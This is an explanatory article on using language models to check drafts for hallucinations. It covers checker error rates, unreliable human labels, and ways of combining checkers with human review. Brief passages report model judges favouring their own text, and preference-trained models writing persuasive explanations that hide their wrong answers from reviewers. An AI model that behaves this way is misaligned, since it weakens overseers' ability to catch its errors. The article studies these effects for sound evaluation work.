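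A different model is a better checker, even without a source. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect repeated errors from a model's internal activations, and adding a second model's activations improved its results for all four writer models. This required access to both models' internals, so using a hosted model as the checker may help less.

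Training can also improve self-checking. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to verify facts before answering. The trained models withheld wrong answers and kept more right ones than a rule of declining to answer whenever samples disagreed. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey, concludes that self-correction can work with large-scale training or reliable external feedback.

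A pass that relies on memory should never add citations, because an invented source is another hallucination and makes readers less likely to check the claim. In *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification*, García, Shi and Feng (2025) propose a pass in which the model simulates fact-checking and writes a plausible source for each claim without looking anything up. They call their experimental results "fabricated", so the paper offers no evidence that this works.

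## When a model checks its draft against a source

When a model writes a draft from a document, the checker can compare the two without already knowing the facts. A model that always attributes *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* to Ian Fleming can still read in a source that John le Carré wrote it. The checker can also verify claims that no model could have learned in training, such as who restarted the pump at Station 4.

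A checker can detect more errors when it has a source, but individual judgements can still be hard. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on several kinds of error. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and on sound texts) was 82.7% when it compared responses with a source and 81.6% when it looked for factual contradictions without one. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the texts came from different collections and another model had planted many of the factual errors.

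Models add unsupported claims even when they are given the source document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard of document summaries run by the company Vectara. In October 2026, the latest models from four leading companies hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries, compared with 5.6% for the older GPT-4.1. An automatic detector produces these rates, so they include its mistakes. Models also fabricate more as documents get longer.

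### Errors that survive a comparison

The hardest errors to catch are small departures from the source. In one example from George and Stuhlmüller, an abstract said a study investigated whether family doctors with their own budgets could get shorter waiting times for their patients. The summary said the study found they could. Almost all the words match, but the summary presents a question as a result. In another example, the abstract reported that immigration had reduced waiting times. The summary added that population policy can therefore affect waiting times and costs, which is a reasonable inference that the abstract doesn't make.

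A draft can also join facts that are separate in the source. Some passages in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession, which can lead a model to credit one with the other's achievements. Every part of the resulting sentence appears in the source, but the connection is false. An invented cause is often the same kind of error, since both events may be real. If the two facts are pages apart, a checker that receives only short extracts may not detect that they concern different people.

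One wrong detail in a long, accurate passage is easy to miss. Hobbs and Hinson tested checkers on 558 summaries of news articles, 57 of which contained an error, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. A commercial checker that evaluated each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57. Their own system, which they sell, caught 33, partly because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time.

A checker's own knowledge makes it harder to catch details that are true but absent from the source. Bao and colleagues label an addition "benign" if the source lacks it but a reader would accept it, and "unwanted" if it is a clear error. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini passed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted content, but 50 of 84 whose worst fault was benign. A developer who wants strict faithfulness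 should therefore tell the checker to reject additions even when they are true.

### How often models catch unfaithful text

Bao and colleagues designed FaithBench to be difficult. They collected summaries by ten models from eight families and kept the articles on which five automatic detectors disagreed most. Eleven people, most of them specialists, then marked the unfaithful passages. The detectors' balanced accuracy was close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, and the best, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 57.7%. The scores are low partly because some of the tested detectors were among those whose disagreements determined which articles were kept. When Tamber and colleagues left out the borderline summaries, o3-mini scored 68.8% on FaithBench. With the same prompt, it scored between 69% and 82% on three less selective collections.

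For a verification pass, the two error rates matter more than their average. The table gives them for newer models in three tests.

| Test | Checker | Unfaithful text caught | Faithful text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, whole answers | GPT-5 | 68% | 27% |
| RAGTruth, whole answers | gpt-6-sol | 94% | 29% |
| RAGTruth, whole answers | Perplexity's decision model | 69% | 3% |
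| LLM-AggreFact, claims | GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% |
| LLM-AggreFact, claims | jev | 77% | 18% |

The first row is derived from scores in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which compared model judges with human ratings of 320 answers about documents. The RAGTruth rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used 2,675 responses written by six older models. The last two rows come from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which drew 45 claims from each of the 11 human-labelled datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Perplexity's model and jev are decision models, which return one of several fixed labels with a probability instead of writing text.

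The general-purpose models wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the faithful text. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, a pass over a draft with 2% of its claims unsupported would flag about 15 supported claims for every unsupported one. These tests contain harder material than most drafts, so the ratio may be better in practice. But the risk of false flags is still a strong reason not to delete a claim on a single "unsupported" verdict.

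Do Rosario and Atef raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, but its balanced accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. However, they had told the model to keep reasoning out of its output, and it often used little or no reasoning at either setting.

The wording of the instructions can greatly change how well a judge performs. In the FACTS test, a slightly modified prompt led GPT-5 to catch 46 of 68 ungrounded answers instead of 19, but also to wrongly flag 69 of 252 grounded answers instead of 18. The new prompt mostly made the judge stricter, though balanced accuracy also rose from about 60% to 70%.

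### How far to trust the human labels

All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people often disagree about what a source supports. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their labellers reached 0.75 on clear cases, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Those figures are from after the labellers had discussed their differences, and before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

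Other collections show a similar range. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports agreement of 0.46 on a comparable scale for its 3,224 answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports 0.81, but its labellers only compared short answers with reference answers. Agreement also depends on the labellers' expertise. When George and Stuhlmüller gave claims about academic papers to non-expert contractors, the contractors agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

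Labellers also tend to forgive a single error in a good text, although by the usual definition one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge every sentence of summaries that people had labelled only as a whole. The human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the result of applying the usual definition to those verdicts. This held for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

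A person reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small and was chosen as likely to contain errors, so it doesn't show how often the benchmarks' labels are wrong overall. But some of the text counted as wrongly flagged does contain errors, so the false-flag rates in the table are probably too high.

Noisy labels may also explain why the best systems have such similar scores. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the top five published systems on LLM-AggreFact are within one point of each other, at about 79% balanced accuracy. On one of its datasets, which contains expert questions, every leading system scores about 60%. A developer choosing between checkers will learn more by testing them on a few hundred of their own claims, labelled one at a time, than by comparing leaderboard scores that differ by a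 point.

### When the writer is also the checker

None of these tests isolates the effect of self-checking. FaithBench comes close, because ten models summarised the same articles and GPT-4o was both a writer and a detector, but it reports GPT-4o's detection accuracy only for all ten writers combined. A proper test would have two models write from the same documents and each check both sets of drafts, with people labelling the claims. If each model passed its own errors more often than the other model did, after adjusting for how lenient each model is overall, the difference would be due to self-checking.

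There are three reasons to expect such an effect, and the evidence for each is indirect.

#### Misreading the source twice

Suppose a model reads "staff" in a source as "engineers" because engineers usually restart pumps in its training text. It will probably make the same mistake when it checks the draft. A self-check against a source, like a check from memory, should therefore catch sampling errors more easily than misreadings.

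*Verification Mirage* provides the best evidence, in a medical-image experiment where models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. The models had the image both when answering and when checking, much as they would have a source document. A model may have misread a scan the same way twice, but a preference for its own answer would produce the same result.

Some misreadings depend on the layout of the prompt. Huang notes that moving a relevant passage to another position in a long prompt changes how well models perform. A model that overlooked a sentence in the middle of a hundred pages while drafting may well find it while checking, when the prompt contains only the passages relevant to the claim.

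#### Preferring its own text

One known fault of models used to grade text is a preference for their own output, according to Do Rosario and Atef, who credit the finding to Panickssery and colleagues (2024). *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses judge models from two companies for this reason. Much of the concern comes from quality ratings, where a familiar style can easily sway the decision about which text is better. Checking whether a log mentions a power surge leaves much less room for taste, so the preference may not carry over to judgments of faithfulness.

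In a small test by Tamber and colleagues, three models counted the unfaithful responses of various writers, including themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 31 of its own responses as unfaithful and 29 of o3-mini's, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini as the most faithful. Gemini, if anything, rated itself lower than the other two did. But a model can be somewhat lenient toward itself without changing the rankings, and these judges had human-labelled examples to guide them, which an ordinary self-check lacks.

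If a model favours text because it assigns the wording a high probability, writing the draft at a high temperature might weaken that preference by producing less likely words. This is speculation, and the high temperature would help only with the details that sampling changed.

#### Deferring to the draft

A checker that sees the whole draft may accept a claim because the surrounding text makes it sound right. Models in the snowballing experiment rejected most of their own false statements when shown them without the earlier answer, and Chain-of-Verification worked better when the draft was hidden.

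A writer's explanation can add to the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* measured whether explanations help raters notice wrong answers. Among wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had accepted without an explanation, model raters caught 72% when they saw an explanation from one version of the open model Tulu 3.1. They caught only 60% when the explanations came from a version trained further on human preferences, apparently because its explanations were more persuasive. The strongest models in the study also tended to write the least revealing explanations for their wrong answers.

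These results concern mathematics and general knowledge, and a source gives a checker firmer evidence to rely on. Still, the checker should receive the claim and the source without the writer's reasoning, because this precaution is easy to take. A developer can also hide the claim by asking the checker a question such as "Who restarted the pump?" and then comparing the answer with the draft.

### What a different checker adds

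Checking a draft with a different model removes any preference the first model has for its own text, but the new checker may still misread the source in the same places. In do Rosario and Atef's data, GPT-6 Astra and jev, which come from different companies and work differently, had almost the same balanced accuracy (73.8% and 73.3%, averaged over the 11 datasets). Both were wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent.

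The overlap is largest on the unsupported claims that a verification pass misses, where a second check would be most useful. GPT-6 Astra passed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, and jev also passed 24 of those 28. The table uses the reported counts to calculate how different ways of combining the two would have performed.

| Rule | Unsupported claims caught (of 198) | Supported claims removed (of 297) |
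|---|---|---|
| Delete what GPT-6 Astra rejects | 170 | 79 |
| Delete what jev rejects | 152 | 54 |
| Delete what either rejects | 174 | 91 |
| Delete only what both reject | 148 | 42 |
| Delete what both reject, and ask a person where they disagree | 174 | 42 |

The last row assumes that the person is always right. Removing a claim when either jev or GPT-6 Astra rejects it catches four more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra does alone, but also removes 12 more supported ones. Requiring both to reject a claim is more useful, since it nearly halves the false removals and still catches three quarters of the unsupported claims. A second checker therefore helps more with keeping supported claims than with finding unsupported ones that the first checker missed.

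Some of the 66 shared errors may not be the models' mistakes. In 42 of them, both models rejected a claim that people had labelled supported. The findings on averaging suggest that some of those labels are wrong, which would mean the models agreed on those claims because both were right. Some claims are also hard for any reader to judge. Even so, the second checker still missed the 24 unsupported claims that both models passed.

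Models from different companies can disagree. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80 answers for faithfulness, and their rankings correlated at only 0.38. But disagreement is useful only if one model is right where the other is wrong, and two noisy judges can disagree often while missing the same errors. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which overlapping errors limited the gain from a second judge. That study concerned scoring against quality criteria, but the result matches what Do Rosario and Atef found for faithfulness.

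#### Small trained checkers

A checker trained only for this task is cheap and doesn't have to resemble the model that wrote the draft. MiniCheck trains its checkers on artificial errors generated with GPT-4. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on four collections, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.5% balanced accuracy, not far below GPT-4o's 77.4%. On FaithBench, one of the four, it scored only 55.7%.

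Such checkers can be unreliable on unfamiliar text. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested the same MiniCheck version on four question-and-answer datasets, and MiniCheck's score for separating faithful from unfaithful answers ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

Newer specialised models have caught up with the general ones. In November 2026, a decision model with 27 billion parameters had the highest published average on LLM-AggreFact, 79.5%. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much as jev. Decision models also return a probability for each verdict, which a developer can use to set a threshold, while OpenAI's service returned no token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. On the 35% of claims where jev was most confident, it passed 2% of the unsupported ones, compared with 23% of unsupported claims overall.

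#### Several checkers together

Adding more checkers has brought small gains at best. Hobbs and Hinson's system combines three models from different providers and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 0.37 points higher in balanced accuracy than its general-purpose model alone, well within the margin of error. As with the two-model rule above, the combination mostly changed the type of error, keeping more supported claims but catching fewer unsupported ones.

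Simple voting can be less accurate than the best checker alone, because two weaker checkers can outvote a better one. On RAGTruth, a vote among three decision models was less accurate than the best of them. Tamber and colleagues found the same on FaithBench, where o3-mini with labelled examples scored 84.0% and a vote that included it scored 80.2%. Liu and colleagues raised balanced accuracy by 2.0 points by consulting a second model only when the best one was unsure. It isn't clear that confidence is the right signal, since Do Rosario and Atef did just as well by sending the same share of claims to the stronger model at random.

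Code is the checker least similar to the model that wrote the draft, but it can't recognize paraphrase. Hobbs and Hinson's system included a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the cases it decided, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. A mismatch between numbers is therefore a good reason to recheck a claim, but not to delete it.

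A developer can also separate the editor from both the writer and the checkers. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat as checkers and a third company's model, Qwen-Plus, to extract the claims and make the edits. Xie and Ni argue that one model in both roles can reproduce its original bias, and they report more consistent summaries. Their method also draws on Wikipedia and web searches, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much using different models contributed.

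### Where people should look

Reviewers find more errors if they don't choose claims entirely at random. GPT-6 Astra and jev disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims, and a person who settled those correctly would have got the best result in the table of rules by reading 15% of the material. The models' written criticisms can also help. George and Stuhlmüller say they would probably have missed many subtle errors without GPT-4's comments. But reviewers should read the source before the comments, because the comments can be wrong.

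Reviewers should also give a verdict on each claim, since people who judge a whole text tend to overlook single errors.

Reviewers have to spend some of their time on claims that every checker accepted, because comparing the checkers' verdicts automatically won't reveal errors they share. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, both models passed 230 claims, of which 24, or about one in ten, were unsupported. The proportion was much lower in Hobbs and Hinson's test, where two models rated 5,911 claims as supported with high confidence and 1.3% of those verdicts were wrong. However, that test counted only high-confidence verdicts and had a smaller share of unsupported claims to begin with. At an error rate of 1.3%, a reviewer would have to read about 230 accepted claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so finding none in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that the text has no errors.
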